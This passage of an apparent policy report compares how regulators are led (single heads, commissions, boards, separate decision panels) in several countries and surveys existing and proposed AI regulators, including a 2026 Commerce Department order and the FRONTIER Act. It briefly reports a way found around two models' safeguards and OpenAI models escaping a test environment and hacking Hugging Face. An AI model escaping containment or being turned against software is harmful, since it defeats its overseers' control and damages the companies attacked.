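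Dixon left in February 2024 before any extra commissioner had joined her, and two commissioners, Des Hogan and Dale Sunderland, replaced her. The Act gives the chair, Hogan, a casting vote in a tie. Any disagreement between two commissioners is a tie, so Hogan could decide every disagreement, and in law Ireland still had something close to a single-head regulator. In October 2025 a third commissioner, Niamh Sweeney, joined despite campaigners' objections to her appointment, and the other two members can now outvote the chair.

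The regulator did not obviously slow down. In August 2024 it went to the High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' posts to train its AI model, Grok. It had never before used that emergency power against a company it supervises for the whole EU, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the regulator fined Meta, LinkedIn and TikTok almost €1.2 billion in total.

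Those fines don't show what the extra commissioners achieved, because the investigations had all begun under Dixon. She had also imposed more than €2.8 billion in fines in her last two and a half years. The totals are a poor measure anyway, because the size of a fine depends partly on the company's turnover, and other European regulators had forced Ireland to increase several of Dixon's. A better test would be how quickly the commissioners finish cases they opened themselves, but few of those have ended.

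### Australia replaces a part-time board

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) opened in 1998 with a mostly part-time board that oversaw a chief executive. In March 2001 HIH, one of the country's largest insurers, collapsed with debts that exceeded its assets by as much as A$5.3 billion. A royal commission led by a judge, Neville Owen, reported in April 2003. Owen blamed the failure mainly on HIH's management, which had set aside too little money for future claims, but he also found that APRA had missed warning signs and acted too slowly.

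APRA's board was only one possible cause. The agency was less than three years old when HIH failed, it had merged staff from older regulators, and many experienced insurance supervisors had left during the reorganisation. Owen still thought the board made matters worse. Government policy and legislation already settled many of the questions that a company's board would decide, so it was unclear which responsibilities belonged to the part-time members and which to the chief executive. He recommended replacing the board with a small group of full-time executives.

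Parliament agreed, and since July 2003 APRA has been run by three to five members, almost all of them full-time. The agency went from a governing board to something close to a multimember commission. It had several leaders both before and after the change, so the case provides evidence about part-time members and unclear responsibility, but hardly any about the number of leaders.

APRA's later record looks better, as no Australian bank failed in the 2008 financial crisis. However, APRA had already introduced stricter capital rules for insurers and a new system for rating each company's risk in 2002, before its leadership changed. Chinese demand also helped the Australian economy during the crisis, and the government guaranteed bank deposits. Even with full-time members, APRA drew criticism in 2019, when a review led by Graeme Samuel, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, criticised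 its strong preference for dealing with companies behind closed doors.

### The Uhrig test

While Owen was investigating HIH, the Australian government asked John Uhrig, a businessman, to review how it governed its public agencies. In his *Review of the Corporate Governance of Statutory Authorities and Office Holders* (2003), Uhrig argued that an agency should have a governing board only if the government can give the board full power to act. By this he meant the power to set the agency's strategy, supervise management, and appoint and dismiss the chief executive.

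Uhrig reasoned from how company boards work. Shareholders can't run the business themselves, so they let directors make the main decisions and hold them responsible for the results. Directors can do that job because they can change the strategy or replace the chief executive. If a minister keeps those powers, the board becomes an extra layer between the minister and the agency's chief executive, and each of the three can blame the others when something goes wrong.

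Where a board can't have full power, Uhrig recommended what he called executive management, in which one chief executive or a few full-time commissioners run the agency, hold its powers and answer directly to the minister. He thought this suited most regulators, because their statutes already define their tasks narrowly. His test therefore rules out a weak part-time board but is neutral between one leader and several. The Australian government used it to abolish the boards of some agencies, including the agency that paid welfare benefits.

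Some scholars of public administration objected that Uhrig relied too heavily on the example of private companies and that two models could not cover so many kinds of agency. His reasoning also creates a problem for regulators that need independence, because chief executives who answer directly to a minister have a clear line of responsibility but no board to shield them from political pressure. Uhrig partly addressed this by recommending that ministers publish their expectations of each agency and that the agency publish a reply, so that outsiders can see what the minister wants.

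The management board of Britain's old regulator, the ICO, clearly failed this test because it couldn't overrule or replace the Commissioner. The board of the new Information Commission comes much closer to passing. It holds the regulator's powers and, under the government's plans, chooses the permanent chief executive after consulting the minister, although ministers choose the non-executive members and pick the chair whom the monarch appoints. An AI regulator with a board that only advises its director would be open to Uhrig's objection, because people outside the agency might think the board was responsible for safety decisions that it had no power to change.

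### New Zealand separates two jobs

A board with full powers can still have trouble, as New Zealand's Commerce Commission shows. The Commission enforces competition law and regulates several utilities. Its commissioners govern the organisation, as a company's board would, and also decide cases, usually in small groups. These jobs call for different skills, since a good competition economist may have little interest in running an organisation and a good company director may know little about competition law.

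In 2025 the New Zealand government commissioned a review of the Commerce Commission by Paula Rebstock, a former chair of the commission, with Allan Fels, who used to head Australia's competition regulator, and David Hunt. They concluded that the commission's structure needed to change. The government then announced reforms that separate governing the organisation from deciding cases.

This was again a move from one kind of board to another. Ministers also wanted stronger competition in groceries, banking and other concentrated industries, and they proposed changes to merger law alongside the changes to the commission. If competition improves, it will be hard to tell how much the new structure contributed. The review is more useful for the weakness it identified, which was that members of the Commerce Commission had two jobs that competed for their time. They had plenty of power, unlike the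 boards Uhrig worried about.

### Why Congress mostly kept its commissions

American reformers have more often wanted to replace commissions with single heads than the reverse. A committee under Louis Brownlow told President Franklin Roosevelt in 1937 that the independent commissions had become a "headless 'fourth branch' of the Government". It proposed moving them into cabinet departments, where a single official would control policy and an independent section would decide cases. In 1939 Congress let Roosevelt reorganise much of the government but exempted the main regulatory commissions.

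The most detailed proposal came in 1971 from President Nixon's advisory council on government organisation, led by the industrialist Roy Ash. The Ash Council's report, *A New Regulatory Framework*, argued that commissions were slow and that nobody could be held responsible for the delay because the members shared the blame. It also said that commissions made policy case by case when they should have written general rules. It added that capable managers did not want to be one vote among five or seven, and that presidents could not coordinate commissions with the rest of the government.

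The council would have merged three transport commissions into one agency under a single administrator. It would also have put single administrators in charge of regulating energy, securities and consumer protection. The president could have dismissed each of them at will. A new administrative court would have reviewed the agencies' decisions in individual cases, so that the person who set policy did not have the final say on every company. The council recommended keeping a commission for broadcasting because it thought one person should not have so much power over what people see and hear. It also proposed a three-member board to enforce competition law.

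The economist Roger Noll examined these ideas in *Reforming Regulation* (1971) and doubted that they would achieve much. He agreed that the commissions performed badly, but noted that agencies under single heads had many of the same faults, which he attributed to the pressures on any regulator. The regulated companies follow its work closely, supply much of its information and challenge decisions they dislike, while the public rarely pays attention. An administrator who replaced five commissioners would have the same staff and face the same companies.

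Nixon published the report for comment but did not push hard for it, and Congress had little reason to act on it without him. Members of Congress saw the commissions partly as their own creations and did not want to hand them to the president. The committees that oversaw each commission would have lost influence, and industries and their lawyers had learned to work with the existing bodies. After Watergate, giving the president more control over regulators became even less attractive.

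Congress continued to create commissions, including five-member bodies for consumer product safety in 1972 and commodity futures in 1974. When President Carter proposed a Department of Energy in 1977, Congress insisted that a commission, rather than the energy secretary, regulate wholesale gas and electricity prices. Two years later, after the Three Mile Island accident, the Kemeny commission recommended replacing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a single administrator, but Carter kept the commission and strengthened its chair.

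The Ash Council did have one major success with a single-headed agency. In 1970 it recommended an agency to bring together the government's work on pollution, and Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency under one administrator. Congress let the plan take effect. The new agency took most of its programmes from cabinet departments, so Congress lost few commission seats. Congress seems to have cared less about which form was better in general than about keeping the commissions it already had.

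A banking crisis did persuade Congress to make the switch. Hundreds of American savings and loan associations, which mostly made home loans, failed in the 1980s under the supervision of a three-member board. In 1989 Congress replaced the board with the Office of Thrift Supervision, led by a single director. The new agency was funded by fees from institutions that could move to another regulator if they found it too strict. In 2008 Washington Mutual, which the agency supervised, became the largest bank failure in American history, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the agency. The industry had disastrous failures under both a board and a single head, which fits Noll's explanation better than the Ash Council's, although the second crisis spread far beyond the companies that the agency supervised.

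### What the switches have in common

Reformers in Britain mostly wanted the ICO to match other regulators. Ireland's government wanted more people to share the work, and Australia and the United States were reacting to financial disasters. The form in place during a failure tended to get the blame, so Australia dropped its part-time board, and Congress dropped first a board and later a single director. None of these governments chose the new form by first measuring how well the old one made decisions.

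A switch after a disaster is likely to look successful even if it changes nothing. Suppose a regulator has a 5% chance of a major failure each year, whoever leads it. The chance of ten years without one is then about 60%, so most governments that reorganised their regulators would see no major failure in the following decade and could easily credit the new structure. Australia's record has been better since 2003 than before, but one failure and one quiet period are too little evidence to show whether this was due to the reform or to luck.

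Each reform was meant to make it clearer who decides what, although some added people at the top and others removed them. Owen could not tell where the responsibilities of APRA's board ended and the chief executive's began. The ICO had a board that appeared to govern but could only advise. New Zealand's commissioners had to run an organisation and judge cases at the same time. The Ash Council thought that commissioners hid behind one another.

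A government that plans to change a regulator's form could learn much more from the change than these governments did. It could keep the agency's powers and budget steady for a year or two before and after the change, and publish how long each type of case takes throughout that period. It could also ask outside experts to reassess a sample of decisions from both periods without telling them which leadership made each one. The legislature would have to require a new AI regulator to keep such records from the first day, because nobody could reconstruct them after a failure had created pressure to reorganise.

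## How can powers be split between a chief, a board and decision panels?

Many regulators combine single-head and board governance. One official may open cases, a board may write the rules and a separate panel may impose the fines. An agency's behaviour depends on who can start a case, who decides it and who can overrule the decision. This is true even of US commissions, even though their members have equal votes.

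### The strong chair

Unlike the other commissioners, a strong chair can decide which proposals come to a vote and run the agency, which includes hiring staff, assigning their work and dividing up the budget. For *Commission Chairs*, Phillips read the statutes of 82 federal commissions and classed 49 as having strong chairs, including 21 of the 23 that regulate private business. For 12 of the 49, the statute doesn't name anyone to run the agency, and Phillips assumed, partly from personal experience, that the chair does so in practice.

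Members of the Interstate Commerce Commission, one of the earliest commissions, chose their own chair, and each came to supervise one or more bureaus. In 1949 a committee advising the Hoover Commission, a review of the executive branch, objected that a bureau chief could hardly "report to five or more masters". It wanted the chair to handle administration and the full commission to keep control of major decisions. President Truman's reorganisation plans of 1950 gave the chairs of the FTC, the SEC and some other commissions control of staff and spending, and let the president choose the chair. President Kennedy extended the model in 1961.

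The change mattered less when commissions made most policy by deciding cases, because commissioners could write opinions themselves. In the 1960s and 1970s, commissions turned to general rules, and courts began to strike down rules that an agency had not justified at length. A major rule now takes dozens of economists, lawyers and specialists, who work for the chair. An ordinary commissioner has at most five assistants. A majority that disagrees with its chair can therefore vote down the chair's proposals but can rarely produce a rule of its own. Phillips concludes that Congress created strong chairs by accident.

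In December 2021, three Democrats on the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, approved a request for public comments on bank mergers. The Republican chair, Jelena McWilliams, opposed it, and the agency's general counsel refused to publish it. McWilliams announced her resignation at the end of the month. The Justice Department later advised that a chair may not prevent a majority from deciding, but it didn't explain how the majority could force a vote. One of the three Democrats was the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who could have his own agency's staff draft documents. Phillips, in *Rulemakings at Multimember Agencies*, suspects that the majority would have lost without access to that staff.

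Chairs are seldom outvoted. According to research that Phillips cites, the chair of the Federal Communications Commission dissented or wrote separately, even in part, in 119 of 9,279 orders, or 1.3%. But a chair who controls the agenda can hold back any proposal that would fail, and most chairs belong to the majority party, so the figure doesn't show how often chairs persuade their colleagues.

Feinstein and Zaring (2024), in *Disappearing Commissioners*, traced 684 members of eleven commissions and found that the average tenure of members other than chairs fell from 6.0 years in the 1980s to 3.9 in the 2010s. Chairs' tenures showed no similar decline. Feinstein and Zaring suspect that members leave because they have so little influence. However, the timing fits only loosely, since most of the reforms that strengthened chairs came decades before the 1980s. Growing partisanship may also have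 made the job less attractive.

Without a vote, a strong chair can do much of what a single director does, such as setting enforcement priorities, opening investigations and having staff issue guidance that companies feel obliged to follow. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission's enforcement staff recommended fining T-Mobile $1.3 million. The chair cut the fine to $100,000, low enough for staff to impose without a vote, so that the company could avoid review by the full commission. But adopting a rule still takes a majority, so a strong-chair commission behaves most like a single-head agency when its chair wants to prevent something and least like one when the chair wants to make new law.

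### Who appoints the senior staff?

Chairs exercise much of their power through staff, so commissioners have fought over who may appoint senior officials. Statutes assign this power differently. The chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission appoints them alone. At the FTC and the SEC, the chair proposes the heads of major units and the commission must approve them. At the International Trade Commission, the chair's choice takes effect unless a majority votes against it, so the chair wins a tie.

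A right to approve appointments can be easy to evade. In the 1960s the FTC's commissioners voted three to one to add 65 senior posts to the list that needed their approval. The chair, Paul Rand Dixon, reportedly called the vote illegal and filled vacancies with acting officials. Commissioners with this right also can only approve or reject candidates, not propose them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had an acting general counsel for more than six months because its chair apparently would not nominate anyone the majority would accept.

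In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), an accounting firm and a campaign group argued that the SEC's constitutional head was its chair, not the commission. The Supreme Court held that the commissioners jointly are the head, and it left in place appointments that the chair proposes and the commission approves. *The Chairman or the Board?* concludes that appointments by a chair alone are probably unconstitutional at many other commissions, and that even those a commission approves are open to doubt.

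### France separates the prosecutor from the judges

Some regulators deliberately keep their leaders out of individual decisions. The table compares four European examples.

| Regulator and type of case | Who brings the case | Who decides it | Who can overturn the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French data protection authority, fines | The president | A sanctions committee without the president | France's highest administrative court |
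| German competition authority, mergers and abuse of market power | A decision division | The same division | The courts, and the economy minister for blocked mergers |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority, contested fines and bans | Enforcement staff | A committee of outside members | A tribunal that hears the case afresh |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority, in-depth merger cases | Staff, after a first review | A group of outside experts | A tribunal that checks legality |

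The French authority, the CNIL, has 18 members, including four parliamentarians and six representatives of the courts, according to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Its president decides whether to seek a penalty and chooses a rapporteur, a member who presents the case. *The steps of the procedure of sanction* (CNIL, 2020) states that the rapporteur can't belong to the sanctions committee, which has five members and a chair. The rapporteur may speak at the hearing but takes no part in the committee's deliberations. The president can order a company to comply but can't fine it, and the committee can't open a case itself.

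In 2013 France's Constitutional Council struck down the telecoms regulator's power to fine companies because the law did not sufficiently separate prosecuting from judging. The regulator had to wait until 2014 for a new law. According to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, warned that its sanctions committee might seem to have prejudged cases under a bill that would have let the committee start urgent proceedings.

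The extra steps take months. In a case against the Paris transport operator RATP, about eight and a half months passed between the president naming a rapporteur on 12 February 2021 and the decision on 29 October, with a committee hearing on 1 July (CNIL's *Délibération n° SAN-2021-019* (2021)). In a case against the health software company Cegedim Santé, about seven months passed between the appointment of a new rapporteur and the decision (CNIL's *Délibération n° SAN-2024-013* (2024)). Two cases can't establish an average, and neither period includes the earlier investigation.

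Annual complaints to the CNIL also rose from 7,300 in 2016 to 16,000 in 2023, according to its president (Denis, in *Réponses de Marie-Laure Denis au questionnaire*). Parliament therefore created a simplified procedure for minor cases. The committee's chair or one other member decides alone, and the fine can't exceed €20,000, as the CNIL explains. The president still brings the case, so the roles of prosecutor and judge remain separate.

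The CNIL's largest fines have mostly survived appeal. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld a €50 million fine on Google in 2020 and a €35 million fine on Amazon in 2022, though in 2019 it reduced an optician's fine from €250,000 to €200,000. Companies have since complained to the Conseil d'État (2025) that the law did not require the CNIL to tell them of their right to remain silent. A single-head regulator that imposed fines would face the same objection.

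### Germany lets the investigators decide

The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has a single president, but around a dozen decision divisions rule on mergers, cartels and abuse of market power. Most divisions cover particular industries. In each case, a division's chair and two other members decide by majority, and the president can't tell them how to vote. The president runs the administration and represents the authority in public, while a policy department helps keep the divisions' decisions consistent.

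A German division both investigates and decides, unlike the CNIL's committee. Its members are career officials who know the industry and the case, so nobody has to explain it to a new group. But officials who have spent months building a case may be reluctant to drop it. Companies rely mainly on the courts for a fresh review, because German judges can re-examine the facts as well as the law.

The Facebook case shows how long this can take, as the authority took three years to decide and the litigation lasted almost six more. The authority opened its investigation in March 2016, and in February 2019 a division ordered the company to stop combining users' data from different sources without their consent. A court in Düsseldorf suspended the order that August, and the Federal Court of Justice reinstated it in June 2020. The EU's Court of Justice supported an important part of the authority's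 reasoning in 2023. The dispute ended in October 2024, after the company, by then called Meta, changed its practices and withdrew its appeal.

Germany also lets politicians intervene openly. If a division blocks a merger, the economy minister can permit it for reasons of public interest, such as jobs. Unlike a minister who gets their way by pressing a regulator's chief in private, the economy minister has to give public reasons and leaves the division's finding on competition unchanged. Sigmar Gabriel used this power in 2016 for the supermarket chains Edeka and Kaiser's Tengelmann, but a court suspended the permission, partly because it thought he might have appeared biased.

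### The UK Financial Conduct Authority's outside committee

The chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is a member of its governing board. Enforcement staff investigate companies and individuals. If the accused contests the case, the Regulatory Decisions Committee decides whether to impose a fine or a ban. It is formally a committee of the board, but its members come from outside the FCA's management, and it has its own lawyers. If the accused settles instead, senior executives approve the terms, which can include a discount of up to 30% on the fine.

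The committee became more separate from enforcement staff after an embarrassing case against the insurer Legal & General. The FCA's predecessor fined the company £1.1 million for mis-selling mortgage-linked policies, but in 2005 a tribunal upheld only part of the case and the fine fell to £575,000. Although the committee was already a separate body, enforcement staff could discuss cases with it in private. A review that year recommended ending this practice and giving the committee its own legal advisers.

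The Upper Tribunal, which hears cases afresh, still disagrees with some of the reformed committee's decisions. In 2023 it rejected the FCA's case for banning three former employees of the Swiss bank Julius Baer. In 2025 it upheld a ban on Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, but cut his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million. These results are weak evidence of the committee's overall accuracy, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

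The FCA has also given some of the committee's work back to managers. Since late 2021, senior staff have been able to refuse an application or restrict a company's business without going to the committee, which still decides contested fines and bans for misconduct. The FCA made the change to act faster when consumers were at risk. An agency can therefore reserve its decision panel for punishment and let managers take urgent protective steps, subject to appeal.

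### The UK plans to abolish its merger panels

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) keeps its leaders out of its largest cases more strictly than the FCA does. Staff review each merger first. If they find a serious enough risk to competition, a group of outside experts takes over. Its members come from a pool of more than 30 people with legal, economic and business backgrounds, according to Covington's *Operational transformation at the CMA* (2026). The law bars the board, including the chair and the chief executive, from taking part in these cases. A finding against a merger needs the votes of two-thirds of the group, so two members in a group of three or four in a group of five.

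The panel system at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) dates from 1948 (Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Consults on Sweeping Reforms to the Mergers and Markets Regimes* (2026)) and is meant to bring a "fresh pair of eyes" to each case. Sometimes this changes the result. In December 2019 CMA staff found that Amazon's purchase of a stake in the delivery company Deliveroo might harm competition, but a panel group cleared it in August 2020.

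Companies can challenge a panel's decision at the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which checks whether the decision was lawful but doesn't rehear the case. When a panel group ordered Facebook's owner, Meta, to sell the image company Giphy, the tribunal rejected most of Meta's arguments in 2022 but sent the case back because the CMA had withheld relevant information. The group reconsidered the case and reached the same conclusion. Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026) says the panels' independence has been one justification for this light review.

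In January 2026 the government proposed to replace the panels with sub-committees of the CMA's board. Weil's *UK Government sets out CMA reform agenda* says that at least half of each sub-committee's members would be non-executive directors or experts from a government-appointed pool, and the rest would be senior CMA staff. The main reason was accountability, because Parliament holds the CMA's leaders responsible for merger decisions that the law forbids them to make. Ministers also expected one board to be more consistent than a series of different panel groups.

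The CMA strongly supports the change. Its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* argues that the CMA's board could then make sure that those who decide cases take account of the board's policies. The two-thirds rule and the tribunal's present form of review would stay. But the board sets those policies with the government's "strategic steer" in mind, so ministers' general priorities could influence individual cases more directly, even if ministers never discussed those cases.

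The technology industry association CCIA accepted that the proposals might improve accountability but feared a loss of business expertise and more confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes (*Refining the UK's competition regime*, 2026). The consumer group Which? called the government's reasoning flawed and saw too little evidence for several of the proposals (*DBT's consultation on refining our competition regime*). The law firm Cleary Gottlieb broadly supported the new sub-committees and noted that the panel system is unusual internationally.

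On 13 May 2026 the government announced a Competition Reform Bill to carry out the plan (Menon, 2026, *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill*). The government had not yet published its response to the consultation, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*. Paul, Weiss expected most of the changes to take effect at the end of 2026 at the earliest, and the panels keep their role until then.

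### What a split costs

Every regulator whose leaders can't decide its cases shares the CMA's difficulty. If a panel blocks a merger that the public wanted, the chief executive can truthfully say that the panel made the decision, and the panel's members rarely appear before Parliament. A law can reduce this problem by requiring the panel to publish its reasons and its chair to answer questions about closed cases, but it can't remove the problem, because a chief who could correct the panel's mistakes could also interfere in its cases.

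Splitting powers can also create rivals. Since 1947 a general counsel appointed by the president has decided which cases to bring before the US National Labor Relations Board, and the board can't overrule a refusal. The first general counsel, Robert Denham, quarrelled openly with the board. In 1950 Truman tried to give the board's chair more control, but the Senate rejected the plan in May, and Truman then obtained Denham's resignation. At the FCA, the Treasury appoints both the chair and the chief executive, so the board can't settle a dispute with the chief executive by appointing a new one. The two sides would have to turn to ministers, which gives ministers more influence.

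A third drawback is that outside members, who are usually part-time, know less than the staff who investigated. Suppose staff wrongly object to 20% of harmless mergers, and a panel that judged each one afresh would repeat the mistake in a fifth of those cases. The agency would then block 4% of harmless mergers. If the panel instead followed the staff half the time, the figure would rise to 12%. A panel therefore needs its own advisers and enough time to question the evidence. Otherwise it delays decisions by months without providing much protection. Germany's system avoids this gap in knowledge, but it does not provide a second review.

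### Who may act alone, for how long and who must confirm

A statute that splits powers has to define what one person may do without a vote. The size of a penalty is a convenient limit, as in the CNIL's €20,000 procedure, but the T-Mobile case shows that a chair can keep a case under the limit by reducing the fine. The limit should therefore apply to the penalty that staff first recommend, and it should also cover decisions to drop a case. At the SEC and the Federal Reserve, a single member can refer to the full board a decision that staff made under delegated powers, but Phillips points out that this doesn't work when staff have failed to act.

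Temporary powers and temporary appointments both need an end date. Dixon could avoid seeking his colleagues' approval because nobody could stop him from leaving acting officials in place. A statute could let a chair fill a senior post for 60 days, after which the other members could choose someone themselves.

The wording of a confirmation rule can decide whether a chair's order survives a tied vote. Suppose the chair of a five-member AI regulator orders a developer to withdraw a model, one seat is empty, and the four sitting members split two to two. The model returns to the market if the order lapses unless a majority confirms it, but stays off if the order stands until a majority cancels it. Italy's data protection authority uses the first rule for its president's urgent orders, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's chair needs no confirmation.

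Requiring the board to confirm an order protects companies better against a reckless chair, but a sound order could expire because the board lacks a quorum. A statute could name a court or a substitute panel to confirm the order when the board can't meet. It would also have to stop the chair from reissuing the same order without new evidence, since otherwise the chair could get around the time limit.

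Other members also need a way to act when the chair refuses. Of the 82 commissions that Phillips examined, only the Federal Election Commission gives any member a statutory right to call a vote on any subject. Phillips would let commissioners choose and demote their own chair, and would give them larger offices. A more limited rule would let any two members put a proposal on the agenda and require staff to draft it, so that the majority has a text to vote on.

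## What forms do existing and proposed AI regulators take?

The EU, Spain and New York have each set up an office to supervise AI inside or under a larger public body. It is therefore hard to tell from an office's name who can fine a developer or take a model off the market. The United States has no federal AI regulator yet, and proposals range from a single official to a board that AI companies would fund.

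### Offices in Brussels, A Coruña and New York

The EU AI Office is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it entrusts this work to the office. The Commission has 27 members, one from each EU country, and decides by majority. Legally, then, a very large board regulates frontier AI in the EU, and most of its members work mainly on other subjects, such as trade or farming. In practice, the office's staff investigate, the commissioner responsible for technology proposes a decision, and the other commissioners can adopt it in writing without meeting.

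The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties took effect. It can now demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before being fined, the company sees the preliminary findings and can reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model but can't restrict one. Italy's data protection president used an emergency power against ChatGPT, but the Act gives no single official a similar power over general-purpose models.

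A national government proposes its country's European commissioner but can't dismiss them. The European Parliament can remove the Commission only as a whole, by a two-thirds vote. The head of the AI Office has no comparable protection, because the Commission can move its senior officials to other posts.

Spain created its AI supervisory agency, AESIA, by royal decree in August 2023, before the EU had finished the AI Act. A director runs the agency from A Coruña under a governing council, much as a chief executive works under a board. But a serving government official, the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, presides over the council and proposes the director, whom the council then appoints. The AI Act requires national supervisors to act independently and impartially, but lets each country decide how many people lead them and whether those leaders are protected from removal. AESIA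 oversees particular uses of AI in Spain, such as software that ranks job applicants, while the European Commission enforces the rules on frontier models.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, places an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services, a single-head regulator led by a superintendent. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general, who is elected separately from the governor, can sue developers that break the law for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, so the office has no record to judge yet, and Congress may override the law before the office has much of one. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the proposed federal FRONTIER Act lists RAISE among the state laws that the bill's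 preemption clause targets.

### The Commerce Department's June order

The federal government restricted frontier models in June 2026 without any AI regulator. On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Participation was voluntary.

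Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its new Mythos and Fable models, even a foreign employee working in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

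On 26 June Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" from the rule for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. At the government's request, OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic about three weeks after the first letter, DW reported. Lutnick attributed the change to his department's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

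The legal basis was new in several ways. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated an AI model, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners of every nationality. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

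Critics called the action arbitrary mainly because outsiders could not check it. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why only Anthropic had received a letter, because Anthropic maintained that other companies' models had the same weaknesses. Some observers suspected a link to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic and OpenAI both called the government's moves excessive, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

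The episode confirms that a single head can act fast, since one signature was enough to end every user's access to two models. It is weaker evidence against single heads in general, because export law lets the department act by private letter without a prior hearing, and a commission under the same statute could have voted in private to send the same letter. But more than one commissioner would have had to agree that the danger was real and that the remedy fitted it.

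### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would replace such letters with a statutory procedure. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would do most of the regular work, but only the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model in an emergency.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, including minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish. The Under Secretary would also receive incident reports and license private "independent verification organisations". Each developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these organisations to check its safety practices. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Under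 Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

The bill has few provisions about the Under Secretary, despite the importance of the post. A single line among the definitions creates the office and lets the Secretary appoint its holder. The Senate has no vote on the appointment, although it confirms the other under secretaries of commerce. The bill provides no fixed term, qualifications, removal protection or budget for the office. An earlier draft gave a similar role to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's existing team for testing models, and authorised $100 million a year for it. Congress could try to protect the Under Secretary from dismissal, since *Slaughter* did not address subordinate officials, but the Secretary would still control the emergency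 powers.

Those powers depend on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An emergency order then has two stages:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
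|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| How long it lasts | At most 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| How the developer can object | Apply within 10 days for a hearing, which the Secretary must decide within 30 days | Sue in the federal district court in Washington |

The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. The Secretary cannot reissue a lapsed provisional order unless the facts are materially different. Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days.

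Two clauses matter more than the time limits. The first bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A Secretary who restricted a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse might never have to defend it in court. The second makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another letter like the one of 12 June on those grounds, but nobody else could act if the Secretary refused.

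In August another sponsor of the bill wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing AI systems, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

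### A FINRA for frontier AI

The main alternative is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members under a public agency's supervision. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers under SEC supervision.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide most of the money. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the situation were grave enough, the body could also coordinate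 a slowdown among developers. The essay doesn't specify how many seats the board would have, who would fill them or how the board would vote.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had roughly similar ideas. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Trump's chief of staff was reviewing the plan in mid-July, and Claims Journal describes its funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role as unclear.

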